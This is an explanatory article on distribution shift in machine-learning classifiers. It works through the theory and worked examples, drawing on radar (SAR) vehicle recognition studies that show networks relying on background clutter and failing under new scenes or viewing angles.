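# Distribution shift: why classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, with cases from radar and other sensors

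## Why accurate training data is not enough

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tank" or "truck" for a patch of a radar image. Developers usually build one by collecting examples (the training data), attaching the correct class (the label) to each, and running an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The classifier is then deployed, meaning it is used on data other than the data its developers built and tested it on. Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data in deployment. It can make a classifier fail even if every training label was correct.

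### Radar echoes and radar images

Radar shows the problem clearly because the same object can return very different signals when conditions change. A radar transmits radio pulses and records their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and the change in frequency gives the speed at which that object is approaching or receding. Engineers call the object they want to find the "target" and all other echoes, such as those from the ground, vegetation or waves, "clutter".

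Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image by combining echoes received along the path of a moving antenna, usually on an aircraft or a satellite. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) notes that engineers have worked for decades on recognising targets in SAR images automatically because the radar works in any weather, day or night. A vehicle typically appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the vehicle blocked the radar pulses. The length of the shadow depends on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar views the ground. On flat ground, an object 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 8.2 metres long at a depression angle of 17° and about 4.3 metres long at 30°. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes the statistics of SAR images as highly sensitive to viewing angle,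 resolution and differences between sensors.

### What a classifier learns

Each training example pairs an input x with its correct label y and is drawn from a joint distribution P(x, y), which determines how often each kind of input appears and which labels go with it. Training searches for the rule with the lowest average error on these examples. Rare inputs affect that average only in proportion to their frequency, and inputs absent from the training data do not affect it at all.

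Developers normally check a trained classifier on a held-out test set, a random portion of the data that they kept out of training. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes such data as statistically identical to the training data but not literally identical. The test catches a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, and it also gives a precise estimate of the error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, the error rate on 10,000 held-out examples has a probability above 99.9% of lying within two percentage points of the true error rate for the distribution that supplied the test set. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality does not hold across domains, where a domain is roughly one setting with its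 own distribution. The usual guarantee therefore lapses when the data come from a different distribution, and enlarging the test set with more data from the old one does not restore it.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A classifier decides whether a patch of a SAR image contains a vehicle. It is right on 99% of patches from open grass and on 50% of patches from towns, where walls and kerbs return strong echoes of their own. If 95% of the test patches show grass, the accuracy on the test is

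0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9655, or 96.6%.

If only 20% of the patches in deployment show grass, the accuracy there is

0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.598, or 59.8%.

Every label is correct in both sets, and the classifier is the same program. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern as sub-population shift, in which both distributions are mixtures of the same parts in different proportions. Developers could have found the weakness by breaking down their test results by terrain, since even 50 town patches are enough to show an accuracy near one half. This check is impossible if nobody collected any images of towns.

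Accurate labels and representative data are separate requirements. A label is accurate if it fits its input, regardless of the other examples. Whether the data is representative depends on the whole collection and its intended use, so the same set of images can be representative for one region and useless for another. Wrong labels do occur in radar data, and work such as *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) deals with training in spite of them. Relabelling corrects these errors, but it does not add images of towns to a collection that shows only grass fields.

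### The kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(x)P(y|x) and as P(y)P(x|y), where the bar means "given". Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. A change in depression angle is a radar example. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* describes a test with SAR images of three target types, using images at 17° for training and images at 15°, 30° and 45° for testing. A tank is still a tank at 45°, but its shadow is shorter and the radar illuminates its surfaces from a different direction.

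A classifier can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) gives the usual explanation, which is that some features go with the label everywhere, others happen to go with it in only one domain, and training favours whichever features lower the average error. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the thing to be recognised is called a shortcut. One example is the clutter around each vehicle in MSTAR, a widely used collection of SAR images of military vehicles. A classifier can rely on a shortcut without losing accuracy until the shortcut stops predicting the label.

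In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but the appearance of each class, P(x|y), does not. The International Ice Patrol, a US Coast Guard unit that warns ships of icebergs in the North Atlantic, counted 1,515 icebergs entering the transatlantic shipping lanes in 2019, 169 in 2020 and 1 in 2021. It relies heavily on satellite images, and it says that telling icebergs from ships is one of its main difficulties with them. If there were 1,000 ship echoes each season, a classifier that gets 95% of icebergs and 95% of ships right would mislabel 50 ships as icebergs every year. In 2019 it would also have found about 1,439 real icebergs, so 97% of its iceberg reports would have been correct. In 2021 at most one report in 51 would have been correct. Overall accuracy is 95% in both years, so it is a poor guide to how likely an iceberg report is to be correct.

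Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. Air-defence operators set what General VanHerck, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), called "velocity gates", which filter out slow clutter (GovExec, 2023). After a Chinese surveillance balloon appeared over North America in early 2023, NORAD altered its filter to let through slower objects with weaker echoes. A NORAD witness, whose testimony openparliament.ca records, thought that the change had probably made it possible to detect the objects that followed, at the risk of more false contacts from birds or windblown dust. The correct label for some echoes had changed from "discard" to "report". This filter was set by hand, so no learned classifier failed, but one trained on the earlier records would have reproduced the old boundary, even though the labels were correct when analysts assigned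 them. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

The last kind is the new-class input, which belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. The International Ice Patrol's report on the 2025 season sorts targets in SAR images into icebergs, vessels and "other", which includes marine life, fishing gear and weather artefacts. Fishing gear is a new-class input for a classifier trained only on icebergs and vessels. Terminology varies. Rainey and colleagues use "semantic shift" for data from new classes, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines label shift as above but illustrates it with a new class.

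Real changes usually involve more than one type of shift. A move from grass to towns changes the clutter, probably changes the proportion of trucks among the vehicles, and may introduce vehicles that are absent from the training data. Distinguishing the types still matters because each correction method assumes that one particular factor has stayed fixed.

### Why a classifier names a known class for every input

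Most neural classifiers compute one score f_k(x) for each class k and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))].

The K probabilities for the known classes are positive and add up to 1 for every input, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The classifier's confidence is the largest of the K probabilities, so it is never below 1/K.

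A second consequence of the formula is that confidence depends only on the differences between scores. If an echo receives a score of 4 for "iceberg" and 1 for "ship", the confidence in "iceberg" is 95.3%. A tangle of fishing gear that resembles neither class might receive −6 and −9, and the confidence is again 95.3%, because softmax discards the evidence that both matches were poor. Adding an "other" class helps with the sorts of fishing gear and marine life that developers put into it, but the classifier must still assign the next unforeseen object to one of its classes, now three instead of two.

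Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common family of networks eventually becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. ReLU networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear function in such a region, which is very unlikely after normal training, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit for almost any starting input, and the confidence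 tends to 1. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so far away all scores approach zero and each of the K classes receives a probability of about 1/K.

How much this matters for real images is open to dispute. Hein and colleagues note that pixel values lie in a fixed range, so nobody can scale an image up forever and the theorem does not apply directly. Rainey and colleagues, for example, map the pixels of their radar images onto the interval from −1 to 1. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) also calls the intuition drawn from low-dimensional diagrams misleading. A handwritten digit with magnified pixel intensities is arguably still a digit, and a deep network filters its input for features useful to its task, so an unrelated image may well produce weak features and modest confidence.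 Both points seem right. Confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the softmax or in ordinary training ensures this, so users cannot assume it for a sensor and setting that nobody has checked.

### Weighting the training data

Under covariate shift there is a correction with a sound theoretical basis, which statisticians usually trace to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted strategy. Each training example receives the weight

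w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x),

the ratio of the input's probability density in deployment to its density in training. Because P(y|x) is the same in both places, the weighted average error over the training distribution equals the plain average error over the deployment distribution. The classifier's developers can use the weights to estimate its error in deployment, or to train it again with the right emphasis.

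In the example of grass and towns, each grass patch gets the weight 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and each town patch gets 0.80/0.05, or 16. On a test set of 1,000 patches, of which 50 show towns, these weights correct the estimate from 96.6% to 59.8%. The weighted estimate is less precise because the 50 town patches now carry four fifths of the total weight, and its standard error rises from about 0.6 percentage points to about 5.7. If the same weights were used in retraining, a mistake on a town patch would count 76 times as much as one on a grass patch.

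Developers don't know the densities of the training and deployment inputs, so they must estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs. One method, described in *Mandoline* (2021), is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. With samples of equal size, an input that this classifier assigns to deployment with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Errors in the second classifier cause errors in the weights, and the largest weights do the most damage. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a predictor can become overly sensitive to a single training example. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the predictor more stable but corrects less of the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) observes that the best power depends on unknowns,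 including the severity of the shift and the accuracy of the estimated ratio.

The weighting method requires that every kind of input in deployment could also have occurred in training. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this condition in terms of the support of the two distributions, which is the range of inputs to which each gives some probability. If the training data contain no towns, then p_train(x) is zero for town patches and no finite weight exists. The calculation may not show this problem. With only grass patches to weight, and the weights rescaled to average 1, the estimated accuracy is 99%, while the accuracy in deployment is still 59.8%.

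Weighting is simpler under label shift because the ratio depends only on the output, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains. Developers of an iceberg classifier would need only the share of icebergs in the old and new seasons. Weighting the inputs doesn't help with concept shift, because the training labels are out of date, or with a new class, because there are no training examples to weight.

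### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can conclude without assuming that P(y|x) is fixed. For a two-class problem, let H be the set of rules that the learning method can produce and h any rule in it. They proved that

e_deploy(h) ≤ e_train(h) + ½ d + λ.

The terms e_train(h) and e_deploy(h) are the true error rates of h in the training and deployment domains. The divergence d is based on how often two rules in H disagree on training inputs compared with deployment inputs. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the combined training and deployment error of the best joint rule, which is the rule g in H that minimizes this sum.

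The bound follows from adding three inequalities. In deployment, h's error rate is at most g's error rate plus the rate at which h and g disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than on training inputs. On training inputs, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most e_train(h) + e_train(g).

The bound is attractive because two of its three terms can be estimated without deployment labels. Labelled training data give the first. Unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate the second, and Ben-David and colleagues again propose doing so by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. But the third term, λ, includes an error rate in deployment, which nobody can compute without deployment labels. Radar users generally have none. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors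 in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) starts from the premise that the true label of an echo in the field is generally unobservable. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), researchers used to neglect λ because they assumed it was insignificant.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label flips. The divergence is zero, yet a rule that was perfect in training is now always wrong. λ is 1, because any rule that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. The inequality still holds, but a user who sees only its first two terms sees two zeros. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that reducing the divergence to zero might not be enough.

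Even with a small λ, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the grass-and-town example, the error on the training mix is 3.45%. The share of towns rises from 5% to 80%, so if some pair of rules disagrees on every town patch and nowhere else, ½d is 0.75 and the bound on the error is 78.45% plus λ. The actual error is 40.2%. Without deployment labels, a user can tell from the measurable terms that the domains differ, but can't get an estimate of the error or a guaranteed upper limit on it.

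### Measuring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A more modest aim is to identify individual inputs on which the classifier is less trustworthy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data, either because its class is new or because it was recorded under new conditions. OOD detectors compute a score for each input, called an OOD score, and compare it with a threshold. Two measures of detector quality are common in the literature, and both come from the older theory of signal detection.

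*EchoHawk* (2026), a study of detecting drones by sound, sets out that theory for a sensor. A detector has a probability of detection, the share of real drones that set off the alarm, and a probability of false alarm, the share of drone-free recordings that do so. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under this curve (AUROC) summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. In OOD detection, unfamiliar inputs take the place of drones, and AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

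FPR95 describes a single point on the ROC curve. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. In *EchoHawk*'s terms, it is one minus the probability of detection at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *EchoHawk* reports detection at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the area under the curve (AUROC), on the grounds that operational counter-drone systems tolerate few false alarms. A detector can have a good AUROC and still detect poorly at these low false-alarm rates.

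Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, which would be a respectable figure. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, along with 4,995 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, and an operator who has to investigate each one will be tempted to turn the detector off.

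## Recognising vehicles in radar images

Researchers have tested most vehicle classifiers for SAR images on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images that two US military research bodies recorded from an aircraft between 1995 and 1997. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. The public release covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

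In the standard test, a classifier learns from 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and identifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% right. The change of angle is a small covariate shift, which lengthens the shadow of an object 2.5 metres high from 8.2 to 9.3 metres. Little else changes between the two sets of images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the same individual vehicles, by serial number, in both sets, and Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from a single grassy location. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also consider the test unrealistic because the test images and their labels are public, so developers know in advance what their methods will be tested on.

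### Clutter as a shortcut

The grass varies slightly from vehicle to vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) that its height, density and water content all affect the echo. In MSTAR, the clutter varies with the vehicle type in much the same way in the training and test images. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods owed high scores to this shared clutter, and warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

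In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Mousa Shaya describes several studies confirming that classifiers rely partly on clutter, the radar echoes from a vehicle's surroundings. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it classified more than 40% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In the same year Heiligers and Huizing highlighted the pixels that most influenced a network's answers and found that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Belloni and colleagues tested a trained classifier with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 33% when they blanked out the clutter and to 27% when they hid the vehicle instead.

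Heiligers and Huizing also obtained 97.2% from images of the vehicle alone, which seems to conflict with the 33%. The difference probably comes from the training. A network trained on complete images can fail without the clutter even if the vehicle alone carries enough information, because its training never required it to classify the vehicle alone. Blanking out a region in the input to a trained network shows whether that network uses the region, while training a new network on only that region shows how much class information the region contains. The two results can differ greatly, and studies of the background shortcut sometimes report one and sometimes the other.

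The brightness of the ground alone can help a classifier identify a vehicle. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise three MSTAR vehicles in the versions of the images intended for display. In those versions, at 30°, the ground is much brighter around the BRDM-2 armoured car than around the 2S1 howitzer. The network's accuracy was 97.2% on display images, but 65.3% on test images that they generated from the raw data with balanced contrast. Some of that drop may be due to the unfamiliar processing, since the network had not been trained on balanced images. When they balanced the training images too, accuracy averaged 88.5%, so a fairer estimate is that ground brightness added about 9 percentage points.

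### Measuring the contribution of each region

Hiding one region at a time gives an incomplete picture because the regions work together. A shadow, for instance, is easier to interpret next to the vehicle that casts it. Li and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the vehicle (T, for target), its shadow (S) and the clutter (C). The result, v, is the network's score for the correct class before softmax, when the network sees only some of the regions and faint random noise in place of the others. The Shapley value of the clutter is the average rise in the score from revealing the clutter, taken over the six orders in which one could reveal the three regions:

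φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(T,C) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(T,S,C) − v(T,S)].

In an invented example, the score is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with the vehicle alone, 1 with the shadow alone and 3 with the clutter alone. It is 6 with vehicle and shadow, 9 with vehicle and clutter, 4 with shadow and clutter, and 12 with all three. The clutter's Shapley value is 3/3 + 5/6 + 3/6 + 6/3 = 4.33, which is 36% of the total score of 12.

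Li and colleagues found that the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks trained on MSTAR, and exceeded the vehicle's share in four of them. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest clutter share, so the standard test did not reveal the problem. Because these networks were trained on complete images, their clutter shares are more direct evidence of reliance on the background than the accuracy of a network trained on clutter alone.

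Li and colleagues point to the signal-to-clutter ratio as the cause. This is the average brightness of the vehicle divided by that of the ground around it, expressed in decibels. It differs between vehicle types but is nearly the same in the training and test images of any one type. For the BTR-70 personnel carrier it is 9.3 dB in the training images and 9.4 dB in the test images, and for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun it is 16.7 dB and 17.3 dB. No type shifts by more than 0.7 dB between the two sets, while the types span more than 7 dB, so the ratio alone narrows down which type a vehicle could be. The ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the background. A vehicle that reflects strongly raises it wherever it is parked, and that part of the signal is legitimate.

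Li and colleagues tested their explanation by adjusting the brightness of the clutter in each image to give a random ratio between 11 and 14 dB, regardless of the vehicle. In the smallest network the clutter's share fell from 36% to 7%. In the largest it fell only from 50% to 45%, although the ratio no longer distinguished the types. The larger networks had apparently learned the texture of the ground, which survives a change in brightness, so correcting the one statistic that researchers have identified is not enough for a network large enough to learn others. Test accuracy also dropped in every network, from 95.7% to 90.3% in the smallest and from 98.2% to 95.2% in the largest.

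### Removing the vehicle from the image

MSTAR might be an unusually bad case because it was recorded in a single grass field. Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. They used a drone to record 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and lorries, in five kinds of scene and at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The collection has about 97,000 distinct images. The published total of 194,324 counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

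Shaya tested whether the background shortcut persists in the new collection. The study is a preprint by a single author, with public code. Its main network is ConvNeXt-Small, a 2022 design for image recognition, which had already learned general visual features from photographs before Shaya trained it further on radar images. A square of fixed size, centred on the vehicle, divides each image in two. The network sees one of four inputs:

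- the full image;
- the background only, with every pixel inside the square set to zero;
- the vehicle only, with every pixel outside the square set to zero;
- the mask position only, a black-and-white map showing where the square lies, with no radar data at all.

The last input is a control. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not centred, so the position of the square might indicate the vehicle's type. The square's size can't, because it is the same for every vehicle. Shaya trained a separate network for each input, using the same masking in training and testing, and repeated each run with three random seeds. A second set of runs used SARATR-X, a network that had learned general features from photographs and then from unlabelled radar images. The table gives average test accuracies in percent.

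| Test | Network | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Mask position only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | ConvNeXt | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | – | 10.0 |
| MSTAR | SARATR-X | 99.1 | 79.2 | – | – | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ConvNeXt | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | SARATR-X | 91.3 | 67.5 | – | – | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | ConvNeXt | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
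| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | SARATR-X | 16.8 | 6.0 | 26.1 | – | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, a 16-pixel-wide frame of clutter around the edge of the image is enough to classify the vehicle with 73.3% accuracy. On ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 vehicle types, the network classifies 63.3% of images correctly with the vehicle masked out, 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The position of the mask explains very little of this accuracy.

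One reason for the high figure may be the way the official test divides the images. Shaya makes no new random division because views of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, but the official same-scene division is itself random. The radar also recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of the orientations in which it sent and received the waves), so each test image has three companions showing the same view. If 70% of all images go into the training set at random, the chance that at least one companion is among them is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. Shaya trained on fewer images, which lowers the chance to about 65%. A network could then do well on the background alone by recognising the exact spot where a vehicle stood. This is still a shortcut, and it inflates the scores on full images too, but it means that the 63.3% is partly a product of the division and doesn't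 measure how much ordinary surroundings reveal about a vehicle.

The square also separates vehicle and background imperfectly. If a pixel covers about as much ground as the resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, the square for ATRNet-STAR reaches 5 or 6 metres from its centre. A van 2 metres high casts a shadow 7.5 metres long at 15°, so the background in such images can include the tip of the shadow, which carries information about the vehicle. Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0% on MSTAR from shadows alone, but two of Shaya's results suggest that shadows are not the main explanation. Enlarging the square on MSTAR from 64 to 96 pixels, which covers more of the shadow, lowered accuracy by less than two points. On ATRNet-STAR, the background-only network fell almost to the level of the mask-position control in new scenes, which would be unexpected if it had learned shapes that stay with the vehicle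 from scene to scene.

The "vehicle only" images are mostly ground. The typical vehicle's bounding box, the upright rectangle that annotators drew around it, measures 45 by 45 pixels, which is about a third of the area of the 80-pixel square. Setting pixels to zero also creates an artificial edge that no real image contains. The training images have the same edge, so it shouldn't cause the kind of sudden failure that Belloni and colleagues saw, but it makes each masked test a slightly different task from the original.

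### A change of scene

A separate official test of ATRNet-STAR uses sandstone and bare-soil scenes for training and urban, factory and woodland scenes for testing. ConvNeXt's accuracy is 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. The background-only network's accuracy falls from 75.6% to 6.9%. The training set may encourage networks to rely on the background, because its bare-soil images show only 11 of the 40 vehicle types. A network that recognises soil can therefore rule out the other 29.

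The vehicle-only network reaches 30.8% in the new scenes, 8 points more than the full-image network, and it is ahead in all three. An unfamiliar background therefore misleads a network that has learned to use the background. Liu and colleagues had suspected that interference from clutter caused the poor results in this test, and Shaya presents the 8 points as a direct measurement of that interference. But they are a small part of the loss. Between old and new scenes, the full-image network loses 74 points and the vehicle-only network loses 64. Some of the remaining loss may come from clutter inside the square. Liu and colleagues also show that buildings and roadside trees can cast a radar shadow over a vehicle, and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap it. Setting the rest of the image to zero removes neither effect.

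Liu and colleagues, who ran the dataset's baselines independently of Shaya, also found that a change of scene severely reduces accuracy. None of the ten networks they compared got more than 33.6% in new scenes. Changing the radar band or polarisation did far less damage to their ConvNeXt's accuracy than changing the scene or viewing angle. Its accuracy was 88.4% when the band changed from X (9.6 GHz) to Ku (14.6 GHz), and 83.1% with unfamiliar polarisations. It fell to 16.5% in new scenes, to 43.1% at new depression angles, and to 21.1% when the network was trained only on vehicles seen from directions between 0° and 60° and tested on the remaining directions.

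Sonar images show the same weakness. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes along a path as SAR does, but uses sound instead of radio waves. In *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, Gerg and Monga (2022) inserted real targets into real backgrounds that were new to their networks. The resulting images fooled the networks, although human operators found them trivial to interpret. A common focusing error in sonar imaging also degraded performance, by amounts that varied widely between networks. Many of the networks relied almost exclusively on coarse patterns in the image, and Gerg and Monga suggest that this may help explain why operators sometimes have to retrain a network completely after a change to the sonar. In *A Perceptual Metric Prior on Deep Latent Space*, Gerg and Cotner (2023) attribute part of the gap between networks and people to the training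 objective, which any set of features can satisfy if it makes the training error small.

### Pretraining on radar images

Additional general training on radar images might make a network pay more attention to the vehicle than general training on photographs alone. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a network as a general foundation for SAR recognition. They took a network already trained on photographs and trained it further on 186,600 radar images from 14 public collections. They hid parts of each image and trained the network to predict features of the hidden parts from the visible ones, which requires no labels. They gave MSTAR's background bias as one reason for mixing so many collections.

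In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X matched ConvNeXt's accuracy on full images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 5.9 points more accurate on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR, and it was ahead with every random seed. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, and suggests that it represents clutter well because it learned to fill in hidden terrain. Nobody has tested this explanation.

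The conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. The background-only networks were trained only on background, so the comparison shows that SARATR-X extracts more class information from clutter when nothing else is available. It doesn't measure how much a SARATR-X network trained on full images uses the clutter. The new scenes partly test this, because a network that depends more on the background should benefit more from its removal. The benefit was 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt, a difference too small to mean much given the variation between seeds. The MSTAR result is also weaker evidence than the 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR, because the 14 collections used to pretrain SARATR-X included MSTAR but not ATRNet-STAR.

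It is unclear which of the two networks does better in new scenes. Shaya got 16.8% with SARATR-X and 22.8% with ConvNeXt, while Liu and colleagues got 19.5% and 16.5%. Training details evidently matter as much as the choice of network. In both comparisons, pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem.

### Gaps in the viewing angle

Unlike the background, the depression angle is normally known to the radar's operator. Recognition systems compare new images with a library of reference images of each vehicle type at various angles, and libraries have gaps. Shaya measured how gaps affect accuracy while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among one, two or three of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR, and was tested on the other angles. There are 14 ways of choosing the training angles. The table shows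 the accuracies, in percent, for the four networks that trained at a single angle.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

These networks score between 83% and 89% at the training angle. Shaya reports that mean accuracy across all choices of training angles is 57% when the nearest training angle is 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

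With a fixed number of training images, using more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Training on both sides of the test angle made almost no difference either. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. Adding a more distant angle can lower accuracy because it leaves fewer images from the nearest one. Training at 15° and 30° gave only 63.9% at 45°. A further mission normally adds images instead of redistributing them, and the experiment didn't cover that case.

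For the official baselines, Liu and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt at 15° on about three times as many images as Shaya used. It scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°, compared with 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4% for Shaya's version. The training procedures also differed, so the comparison is rough, but the extra images seem to have helped with the small gap in angle and not with the largest one. Scores fell as the angle increased in both versions, so the pattern doesn't depend on one author's code.

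Accuracy also depends on which angles are compared, not only on the gap between them. It is 41.6% between 45° and 60°, a gap of 15°, but 47.4% between 45° and 15°, a gap of 30°. Shaya suggests, again without a test, that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. Shadows actually change fastest at shallow angles. An object 2.5 metres high loses 5 metres of shadow between 15° and 30° but only about 1 metre between 45° and 60°. Layover fits the results better. The top of an object is nearer to an airborne radar than its base, so in the image it appears shifted towards the radar, by the height times the tangent of the depression angle. For the same object this shift grows by 0.8 metres between 15° and 30° and by 1.8 metres between 45° and 60°. Recognition carries over best between 30° and 45°, where neither the shadow length nor the layover shift changes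 by more than 2 metres.

### Gaps for some vehicles only

A real library is more likely to lack a few vehicles at a given angle than all of them. To imitate this, Shaya trained the network on 30 vehicle types at two angles, with 115 images at each, and on the other ten types at only the first angle, with all 230 images there. Shaya then tested it at the second angle. Shaya ran the experiment four times, with a different ten types missing from the second angle each time. This made it possible to measure the accuracy for every type when it was missing and compare it with that of the earlier networks, which had trained on no images at the test angle. The figures below are again percentages.

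| Angles (first, then test) | Accuracy when all types are missing at the test angle | Accuracy for the ten missing types when the other 30 are present | Accuracy for the 30 types present | Images of missing types given the name of a type present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| 15°, 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| 15°, 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 |

At the widest gap, accuracy for the missing types falls from 22.4% to 9.0% because *other* vehicles have reference images at the test angle. The classifier gives the wrong name to 91.0% of images of the missing types, and 98% of those wrong names (89.5 of the 91.0 percentage points) belong to types that the library holds at 60°. If the errors were random, that share would be 77% (30 out of 39). Even at the smallest gap, the observed share is 84%.

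Training encourages this behaviour because none of the training images at 60° shows any of the ten missing types. A network can reduce its training error by treating the general look of a steep view as evidence against those types. In deployment they do appear at 60°, and the same evidence then counts against the right answer. The appearance of the angle has become a shortcut to the class, much as the grass did in MSTAR. Because softmax leaves no probability for "none of these", the network still names a specific vehicle, and at the wider gaps it is usually one that the library includes at that angle. Adding an "unknown" class would not obviously help, since the correct type is already one of the network's classes, with 230 training pictures, all from another angle.

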